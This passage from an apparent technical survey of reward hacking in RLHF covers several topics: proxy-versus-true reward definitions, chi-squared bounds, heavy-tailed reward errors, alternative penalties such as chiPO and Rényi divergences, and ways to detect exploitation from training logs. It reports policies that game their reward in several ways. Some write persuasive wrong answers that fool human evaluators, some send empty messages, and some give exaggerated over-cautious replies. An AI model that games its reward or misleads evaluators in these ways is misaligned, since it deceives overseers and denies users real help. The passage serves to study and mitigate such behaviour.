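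Definitions of reward hacking also conflict when quality rises less than the score. At β = 1, the proxy reward has risen by 0.176 and the true reward by 0.097, so 45% of the apparent gain is not matched by the true reward. This is not hacking when judged against either the policy's peak or the reference policy. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as requiring a fall in the true preference, so this case would not count there either. In their study of persuasive wrong answers, Wen and colleagues use a looser standard, which requires a large gain on the training reward without a matching gain on the intended one.

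Gao and colleagues treat the gap between proxy and gold reward as a sign of how far the policy is exploiting the proxy, though part of the gap can come from random error in the scores rather than unintended behaviour. The gap is also meaningful only when both rewards are on the same scale. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy on held-out comparisons before measuring the gap, but a developer who compares raw scores with human ratings has no common scale.

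A policy can also improve on some prompts while exploiting the reward model on others, which an average over all prompts hides. Suppose training raises true reward by 0.3 on 80% of prompts and lowers it by 0.9 on the other 20%. The average gain is 0.06, so the policy counts as an improvement over the reference policy. If the exploited prompts made up 30% of the total, the average would be −0.06 and the same policy would count as hacking. The overall verdict therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which may differ between training and use.

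*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines individual samples from models that work with images and text, using an independent check to mark hacked responses. Hacked responses were more common among samples where reinforcement learning had raised the proxy reward above the supervised model's than among all samples. This held across several reward designs and model sizes. Comparing each sample with the supervised model's response also helps to separate faults that reinforcement learning strengthened from weaknesses the supervised model already had.

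### A certificate of improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 gives a minimum for the gain in true reward, using quantities that don't require anyone to know the true reward of the new policy's responses. It needs the correlation r, the standard deviations σ of both rewards under the reference policy, the average proxy rewards, and the χ² divergence. For a chatbot that answers each prompt once, the χ² divergence is

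χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − 1

averaged over the policy's own responses. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If the policy never gives a response that is impossible under the reference policy, then

[J_true(π) − J_true(π_ref)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · { [J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π_ref)] / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }

The left side is the real improvement, in standard deviations of the true reward. If the right side is above zero, the policy is better than the reference policy.

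The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that when responses come from π instead of π_ref, the average of any quantity changes by at most its standard deviation under π_ref times √χ². The proof scales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref, then applies this bound to the proxy reward minus r times the true reward. This difference is the part of the proxy reward that the correlation doesn't explain, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². The proxy gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), which can be rearranged to give the theorem.

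For the three-response example, σ_proxy is 0.314, σ_true is 0.307 and r is 0.87. At β = 1, the proxy gain of 0.176 is 0.56 standard deviations. The χ² divergence is 0.439, so the subtracted term is √(0.242 · 0.439), or about 0.33. The difference, divided by r, is about 0.27. The other rows follow in the same way, with all gains in standard deviations:

| β | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed minimum gain | Actual gain |
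|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.043 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.439 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.65 | 1.34 | 5.18 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 39.6 | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| 0.25 | 8.98 | 925 | −6.87 | −6.48 |

The theorem certifies the policies in the top three rows, including the one at β = 0.65, which is past its peak. At β = 0.5, the policy is hacking its reward despite the correlation of 0.87, because the exploit has become about 200 times as common and accounts for 98% of the χ² divergence. The same correlation was enough at β = 1, where the policy had moved much less from the reference policy.

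A bound below zero does not by itself show whether a policy is reward hacking or genuinely improving. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a policy can improve both rewards but no policy can get a positive bound. From a bound of −0.44, a developer can conclude only that the policy could be that much worse.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. With g for the proxy gain in standard deviations, their minimum is

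r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

This gives 0.31 at β = 1 and −0.43 at β = 0.5, which are exactly the actual gains. They match because the example has only three responses, so only two true rewards have the required mean, variance and correlation, and the example's happens to be the worse one. For a real prompt, the worst case could be much worse than the actual gain. The refinement also doesn't certify any extra policies, since for a positive proxy gain both bounds are above zero exactly when g² is greater than (1 − r²) · χ².

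### Estimating the correlation and the divergence

To estimate r, a developer has to measure true reward on a sample of the reference policy's responses, and rare exploits are likely to be missing from that sample. In the example, a sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no exploit. The two rewards match exactly in such a sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the subtracted term is zero. At β = 0.5, the theorem would then appear to guarantee an improvement of nearly 3 standard deviations for a policy that is worse than the reference policy. A sample with one exploit would give a correlation of about 0.76.

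Laidlaw and colleagues show that an accurate reward model must correlate highly with the true reward. If its mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. But that error has to include rare responses, so it is also hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues say that the correlation can be estimated only approximately and that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried a range of values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for their RLHF task.

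The χ² divergence is also hard to estimate. For a language model, each response's ratio π/π_ref is easy to compute from the two models' token probabilities, but a few enormous ratios can dominate the average. If those responses are missing from the sample, the estimate comes out too low and the policy looks safer than it is. In their simulated control tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate the ratios with a separate network. To keep training stable, they limited the network's effect on the reward and discarded the top and bottom 1% of values when averaging. In the example, such trimming would remove more than half of the exploits at β = 1. Liu and colleagues found suspiciously small ratios in two of their environments and thought the network might be undertrained or unable to capture rare events.

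Even perfect estimates would rarely be enough to certify an improvement at the KL divergences common in RLHF. χ² is at least e^KL − 1, because the average of a ratio is never less than the exponential of its average logarithm. At 6 nats, the lower end of what Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their style experiments, √χ² is therefore at least 20. With r = 0.87, certifying an improvement would require a proxy gain of at least 9.9 standard deviations at 6 nats and 73 at 10 nats. Raising r to 0.99 reduces these figures to 2.8 and 21.

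The theorem is more practical for best-of-n because, if no responses tie, the divergence has an exact formula, χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If a prompt's proxy rewards are normally distributed, the expected proxy gain is also known, so one can calculate the lowest correlation at which the theorem guarantees an improvement.

| n | KL (nats) | χ² | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Correlation needed |
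|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 3.24 | 0.99 |

The theorem's guarantee requires only a moderately good proxy when picking the best of 4 responses, but a nearly perfect one when picking the best of 1,000. A weaker proxy may still do well in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the theorem to argue for a penalty based on χ² divergence, which the next section covers.

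### When human approval is the flawed proxy

The definitions and the theorem all take the true reward as given, but even a gold model has faults. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy directly on their 8-billion-parameter "true" reward because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation. Outside such experiments, the usual standard is human judgement. Gao and colleagues point out that their design can't capture overoptimisation that arises when labels differ from what people want. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

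Wen and colleagues separate three rewards that are often confused because the word "human" is used for all of them: the score used in training, the approval of individual people working under time limits, and what the designers want, which in their experiments is correctness. In the programming task, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

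The reward therefore passed the usual check. It predicted human judgement nearly as well as another human would, and better than the answers' actual correctness did. More evaluation of the same kind would only have reinforced the conclusion that the trained policy was an improvement. Exploits of this type are also more harmful than gibberish, because people can recognise gibberish and reject it.

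Approval can also fail to reflect genuine improvement. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness, correctness rose but approval hardly did, so a developer relying on approval might have discarded the better policy.

When a task has checkable answers, researchers can tell reward hacking from genuine improvement by comparing the change in approval with the change in correctness. Wen and colleagues did this for the story questions and the programs. Three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answer to each story question, and each programming problem had 34 tests on average. They also measured how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that both the original and the trained model had got wrong, so that a difference in difficulty could not explain the result. The evaluators did not know which model had written an answer, and they earned more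 for judging it correctly.

The same comparison can also remove the suspicion that a policy is reward hacking. No one could have distinguished Chandna and colleagues' corrected run on the story questions, described in the ICLR blog post, from the original run using approval figures alone.

Performance on a checkable task is evidence of genuine improvement only as long as training hasn't targeted the check. The two simplest programming tests were objective, but they stopped reliably indicating correctness once the policy was optimised to pass them. Success on checkable problems also doesn't show how the policy behaves on tasks nobody can check, where developers rely on reward models most.

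For those tasks, the best available evidence is slower review by people who know the subject and have the sources and tools to verify an answer. Tools may not be enough if reviewers have too little time. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators could run each program and write their own tests, but in the time allowed they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. Careful review of every response is too expensive, so developers can apply it to a random sample from both the trained policy and the reference policy, and check whether quick approval and careful review favour the same policy.

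Some disagreements over whether a model has improved or hacked its reward are about the goal, and more time won't resolve them. For example, Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers learned to copy text from the source. Whether that was an improvement or reward hacking depends on whether the designers wanted accurate extracts or summaries in new words, and a reviewer can't judge it without being told which they wanted.

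## Why the KL penalty can fail at any ordinary strength

In the three-response example, a β of 0.8 keeps the exploit rare, but only because the exploit scores no more than 3. If it scored 300, keeping it about as rare would take a β of about 80. The good response would then be slightly less common than under the reference policy, so no value of β would let the developer both prevent the exploit and improve the policy.

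### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens when the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that high scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Formally, let F̄(x) be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above x. The scores are heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0, e^(sx) · F̄(x) grows without limit as x increases. A power law such as F̄(x) = 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

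Now pick a high score t and a constant c, and build a policy that scores above t a fraction c/t of the time. Within the groups above and below t, leave the relative probabilities as they were. The policy moves a probability of about c/t to responses worth more than t, so its average proxy reward rises by about c or more. Its KL divergence is at most roughly

(c/t) · log(1/F̄(t))

With a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) eventually falls below s · t for any positive s, however small. The divergence then falls below c · s, so it can be as close to zero as we like. For c = 10, the exact divergences are:

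| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL if F̄(x) = 1/x³ (heavy) | KL if F̄(x) = e^(−x) (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

Under the power law, the policy can achieve the same gain in proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by getting it from fewer and more extreme responses, whereas under the exponential distribution the gain always requires nearly 10 nats. Since the gain c can be any number, a heavy tail allows unlimited proxy reward with divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so the penalised objective has no maximum at any β. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite.

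If the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can hardly change its average. The policy then has an enormous score but is no better than the reference policy, an outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. It is catastrophic in the sense that all the optimisation was wasted; their theorem does not require the policy to get worse.

They also proved that a weak penalty does no harm under different conditions. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Gao and colleagues' calculation with normally distributed noise is one such case.

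Strictly, no language model's reward can be heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited context can write only finitely many responses, so their scores have a maximum. A heavy tail still matters in practice if the scores follow it far enough for a few responses to dominate the average. Kwa and colleagues checked for this in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

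Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence scored 2.24, while the Llama model's outputs averaged 0.33. The model would produce that sequence with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. Picking the best of 1.7 million ordinary samples from the model would give the same divergence.

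If errors with these light tails were also independent of the true reward, the theory would rule out overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues measured it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because responses that fool a reward model tend to have features that people dislike. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

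Even a mild dependence can undo the favourable result. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet nearly every response with a very high proxy score gets it from a large error, so its true reward is at most 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worse case, in which the errors have their thickest tail where the true reward is lowest. Maximising the proxy then drives the true reward down without limit.

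Adjusting β automatically to hold the divergence at a target does not protect against heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it gives an exploit and how extreme the exploit is. The policy can raise its proxy reward while staying at the target by making the exploit more extreme and lowering the quality of its answers to compensate. They expect its true reward to end up near the reference policy's. Bounding the reward would prevent this but can introduce new errors. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

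### How χ² treats rare responses

The KL penalty on a response grows linearly in its log-ratio, and the χ² penalty grows exponentially. The difference is largest for behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows:

| Frequency under the reference policy | KL of always doing it | χ² of always doing it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 999 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 999,999 |

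A KL penalty is about 11 times as large for constant nonsense (the last row) as for constant flattery (the first row), whereas a χ² penalty is about 430,000 times as large.

Using χ² as the penalty changes the optimal policy. To maximise E[r] − β · χ², set the slope for each response equal to a constant λ, which gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, r(x, y) − λ) / (2β)

with λ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier now grows in proportion to the reward above a cut-off instead of exponentially. In the three-response example, these two policies have the same average proxy reward, 0.955:

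| Penalty | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL (nats) | χ² | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.362 | 0.198 | 1.20 | 39.6 | −0.03 |
| χ², β ≈ 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.877 | 0.026 | 1.77 | 7.4 | 0.82 |

The χ² policy is further from the reference policy in KL divergence but performs much better. It gets its score from the good response, and reinforcing that response incurs little penalty because the reference policy gives it 10% of the time. The highest true reward at any β is 0.91 with the χ² penalty and 0.205 with the KL penalty.

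The example favours χ² because the exploit is much rarer than the good response under the reference policy. χ² would penalise an excellent answer that the reference policy almost never gives as heavily as an equally rare exploit. Below β ≈ 0.0034, the χ² penalty is also too weak, and the resulting policy is worse than the reference policy. At β = 0.001, it always gives the exploit.

When the scores are heavy-tailed but have finite variance, the χ² divergence has a clear advantage over the KL divergence. By the inequality behind Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, a policy whose χ² divergence approaches zero cannot make a large gain in average proxy reward. For the power-law policies in the first table, χ² is about 100 · t, and it rises from 10,000 to a million while the KL divergence falls from 1.06 nats to 0.02.

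Laidlaw and colleagues, whose lower bound on true reward depends on χ², compared the KL and χ² penalties in their RLHF test. They trained each policy with five random seeds and several coefficients, then reported the median true reward at the best coefficient. The KL penalty reached 16.81 (± 0.27) and the χ² penalty 16.94 (± 0.07), compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 (± 0.80) without a penalty. The brackets show standard deviations across seeds.

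A well-chosen KL penalty therefore prevented reward hacking in this test. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs. The better evidence for χ² is that its results varied less between seeds and held up over a wider range of coefficients. The wider range matters because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best coefficient, which a developer can't do.

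### Tasks with many steps

Laidlaw and colleagues found larger differences when they changed what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation. The alternative compares their occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy ends up in each state s and takes each action a there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a)]

The sum runs over time steps t, the discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

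Small changes in action can add up to a very different state. Suppose a reading goes up or down by one unit at each step, and the reference policy makes the two equally likely. A policy that raises the chance of going up to 60% diverges from the reference policy by only 0.02 nats per step. After 100 steps, the reading is on average 20 units higher than under the reference policy, a difference of two standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues saw this in a simulator of diabetes treatment whose proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

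The table gives the median true reward in their four multi-step environments, with standard deviations across seeds. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Reference policy, untrained | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
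| KL, actions | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| KL, state–action occupancy | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| χ², state–action occupancy | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |

In pandemic and glucose control, policies trained with action-level penalties avoided disaster but barely improved on the reference policy, whichever divergence the penalty used. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that, in general, almost no action-level penalty can guarantee a minimum true reward.

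A chatbot that answers each prompt once takes a single action, the whole response, so the two comparisons are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train language models to use tools and hold long conversations, where the policy's choices affect what it sees next.

### Coverage and χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reached χ² by a different route. They asked how far a reward model's accuracy on its training data carries over to a new policy. Their measure is the coverage coefficient C(π), which equals 1 + χ². (They define χ² itself as half the usual quantity, so their coefficients are not directly comparable with Laidlaw and colleagues'.)

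If the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε on the reference policy's responses, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error on another policy's responses is at most ε · √C(π). KL divergence gives no comparable limit. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, C(π) is about 40.6, so the average error could be as large as 6.4ε, even though the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only 1.2 nats.

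Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO's loss has β · log(π/π_ref), χPO has

β · [π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)]

and it clips very large differences between the two responses in a pair. The new term corresponds to a χ² penalty. The logarithm stays because a pure χ² penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and one can't then recover its reward from the policy, as DPO's derivation requires. Any positive weight on the logarithm is enough for the proof. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the new penalty lets a response become roughly 11 times as common at most, while a KL penalty could allow a factor of about 22,000.

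The guarantee compares χPO's policy with any other policy π* one cares to name. Leaving out constants, its shortfall in true reward is at most

ε · √C(π*) + β · C(π*) + ε²/β

The second term is the improvement lost when the penalty is too strong, and the third is the damage done when it is too weak. With a well-chosen β, the total shrinks in proportion to √(C(π*)/n), where n is the number of comparisons. The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and no method could guarantee much more from a fixed dataset. DPO's known guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered policy it might have produced. The stronger guarantee comes from caution about poorly covered responses, which theorists call pessimism. A later section describes reward models that build it in.

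Huang and colleagues constructed a small case that shows the difference between DPO and χPO. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other responses are so rare that a dataset of n comparisons may well contain neither. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the fitted reward model ranks them in the wrong order. All remaining responses are worth 0. For n = 1,000 and β = 0.032, DPO's optimal policy gives the overrated response more than 99.9% of the time, while χPO's gives it 0.8% of the time. A larger β helps DPO, but even at the best β, it gives responses other than the safe one about 6% of the time. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every β.

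The paper then reports experiments it calls preliminary, on the Reddit summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with a baseline. The figures are win rates with standard errors over three seeds, and an epoch is one pass through the data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
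| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the standard DPO setting in the first row, the two methods are indistinguishable. χPO degrades far less than DPO when β is small or training is long, though at β = 0.05 it also declined by the fourth epoch. Part of its advantage comes from stronger regularisation, since χPO keeps the policy closer to the reference at the same β. The table doesn't show how DPO with a larger β would compare.

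The guarantee also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which real data may not fit. It therefore doesn't protect against labellers who consistently reward the wrong thing. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the same guarantee if preferences don't reduce to a single score. The best β also depends on quantities that nobody can measure from the data.

### A reference policy that imitates people

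Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference policy, which this report has so far treated as safe, is only a model of people whose behaviour developers trust. Suppose those people never do some harmful thing and the model does it 1% of the time. The model is still an excellent imitation, with KL(people ‖ model) of 0.01 nats. A policy that always does the harmful thing has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the model, which is within an ordinary KL budget, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

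A careful imitator can't avoid leaving such openings. In an unfamiliar situation, its training data don't settle what people would do, so it must give some probability to many things they would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove how serious this is for an idealised imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data, there is a longer one that adds the instruction "after event E, switch to maximising the reward". If E has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well. The longer one is penalised only for its extra length, which multiplies its weight by 2^(−Δ), where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to write the instruction.

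Switching to reward maximisation after E therefore adds at most about Δ bits of divergence. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the total is 13.9 nats over the rest of the policy's existence. Training the imitator on more data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the researchers show that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

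One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open pretrained model. The policy played a teacher in a chat, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The researchers first tried a fixed β, as in most RLHF work. Once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a β large enough to stop that prevented the policy from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation.

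With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the classifier gave each one a safe, neutral score of 0.5. The first few empty turns used most of the budget. After those, the reference model also assigned high probability to empty turns, so further ones added almost no KL divergence. The 10-nat policy did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained reference model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

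A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to something the reference policy would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often, so the trained policy probably diverged more from human behaviour than from the reference policy. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget contained at least as large a share of silence despite a lower divergence per token, which is another reason to monitor the total.

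The experiment used a crude reward, and the theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build, so neither shows that a production model would fail in this way. But changing the divergence doesn't remove the problem. A χ² penalty would raise the penalty for a 20-bit switch from 13.9 nats to about a million, but it would still measure distance from the imitator. Total variation, another common distance, does worse than KL. The researchers prove that a penalty based on it increases the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even when the reference policy is perfect.

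One proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. With high probability, staying close to this imitator implies staying at least as close to the real person. No one yet knows how to compute this imitator for a language model.

### Later tests and current practice

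The most direct recent test is in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026). They replaced KL with Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), and higher orders give even more weight to large probability ratios. They accept that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary text, so they created heavy tails by raising scores to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rewards and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. Gold reward rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

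In a second experiment, a policy attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model by sending it raw token sequences that did not have to form readable text. This time, the extreme scores came from the reward model's own weaknesses. As in the first experiment, gold reward rose and then fell under the KL penalty but held up under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4.

Both experiments used a coefficient of 1 for every penalty. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs were also more strongly regularised, and a larger β might have helped the KL runs. The supporting theorem also does not cover these experiments, because it limits the gain in proxy reward for a fixed Rényi budget and they used a fixed coefficient. A policy that always scores above t has a divergence of log(1/F̄(t)) under KL and under every Rényi order, so with a truly heavy tail a fixed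 Rényi coefficient also leaves the objective without a maximum. The χ² penalty without the logarithm avoids this if the variance is finite.

Later theoretical work has narrowed the case against KL. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied training that keeps collecting new comparisons. For a broad class of penalties, including KL and the mixture of KL and χ² behind χPO, they prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, with a constant that depends on the penalty. They also cite a 2025 proof by Zhao and colleagues that KL-regularised learning from a fixed dataset can succeed when the data cover just one good policy. Huang and colleagues found that DPO lacks this kind of guarantee. However, Wu and colleagues measure the shortfall on the penalised objective, so their result doesn't show how much true reward a policy loses when β is small.

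Distance from the reference policy is only a rough guide to the reward model's accuracy, whether measured by χ² or KL. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* instead sorts responses by whether they contain any token that the reward model's training data would not support at that point. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between responses without such tokens, about as often as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of comparisons between responses with them. The method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged.

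Few developers seem to have switched to χ². *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a token-level KL penalty as the mainstream choice, and Ackermann and colleagues and Wu and colleagues describe the field similarly in 2026. The larger change has been to drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason at length, omits it on the grounds that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer.

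## Detecting it from logs, samples and second evaluators

Whatever penalty a developer uses, someone still has to notice when a run begins to exploit its reward. Much of the evidence is available without opening the networks. It comes from the curves that training software records anyway, from the responses themselves, and from evaluators that play no part in training. (The next section covers signals from inside the reward model and the policy.)

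### The run's own curves

Proxy reward rises in both good and bad runs, so a rise doesn't reveal reward hacking. Training loss is no more helpful. *EvalStop*, a proposal for managing shared training clusters, notes that the loss keeps falling while a policy exploits its reward.

Comparing the policy's scores with those in the reward model's training data is more informative. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early policies at Anthropic that gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as telling users who expressed slight displeasure to seek therapy. The researchers plotted scores for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately. The policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were in the normal range.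 A single average would have hidden this difference. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness.

A good policy should also score above most of the old data, so high scores alone don't prove reward hacking. In that range, though, the reward model has few examples and the comparisons are harder to judge. The team's latest reward model agreed with labellers on 74% of comparisons from the original dataset, but on only 67% of those from later, better policies.

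KL divergence is just as ambiguous. Lambert shows the log of a healthy GRPO run that trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model directly from its pretrained state, with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. A program checked the answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. The run therefore shows that unpenalised divergence can accompany real learning, but not that it is safe with a learned reward model. Lambert adds that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. *It Takes Two* (2024) doesn't use KL from the reference policy as a measure, citing "no clear correlation" with model quality.

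A low average divergence doesn't rule out reward hacking either. Habits such as flattery require little KL divergence, as the earlier examples showed, and averaging can obscure rare exploits. Suppose that on 1% of prompts a policy always gives an exploit that the reference policy would give one time in a million, and that it matches the reference policy on the rest. Its average divergence is only 0.14 nats. Recording the divergence for each prompt and reading the responses with the highest values would expose the exploit.

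Plotting proxy reward against √KL can reveal a change in what the policy is learning. Bai and colleagues found that this plot was nearly straight for much of training, and hoped that the regularity might help researchers detect unexpected behaviour. For a small change in the policy, reward grows in proportion to the change and KL in proportion to its square, so reward grows in proportion to √KL. In the three-response example, the proxy gain divided by √KL is 0.49 at β = 2, 0.55 at β = 1, 0.78 at β = 0.5 and 1.10 at β = 0.25. The line steepens as the exploit takes over, which would look like faster progress on a dashboard. A bend is a reason to read samples but not proof of an exploit, because the small-change argument eventually stops applying in any run.

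### Entropy, diversity and length

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's responses are: H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)], averaged over its own samples. It is also one part of the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −E[log π_ref(y|x)] − H(π)

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy's responses are improbable under the reference policy. Suppose both terms start at 10 nats for a prompt. In one run, entropy falls to 4 and cross-entropy stays at 10. In another, entropy stays at 10 and cross-entropy rises to 16. Both runs have a divergence of 6 nats, but the first policy has narrowed to a few responses that are about as probable under the reference policy as its earlier responses were, while the second is writing text that the reference policy would rarely produce. The training code already computes both log-probabilities, so telling the two cases apart takes no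 extra work.

Falling entropy doesn't prove reward hacking. Bai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning typically makes a model's output much narrower, and they worried that this would distort their coding tests. So they tried several sampling settings for a 52-billion-parameter code model before and after RLHF, allowing up to 100 attempts per problem. With the best settings for each model, the RLHF version solved more problems at every number of attempts, which suggests that the narrower distribution hadn't reduced useful variety on this test.

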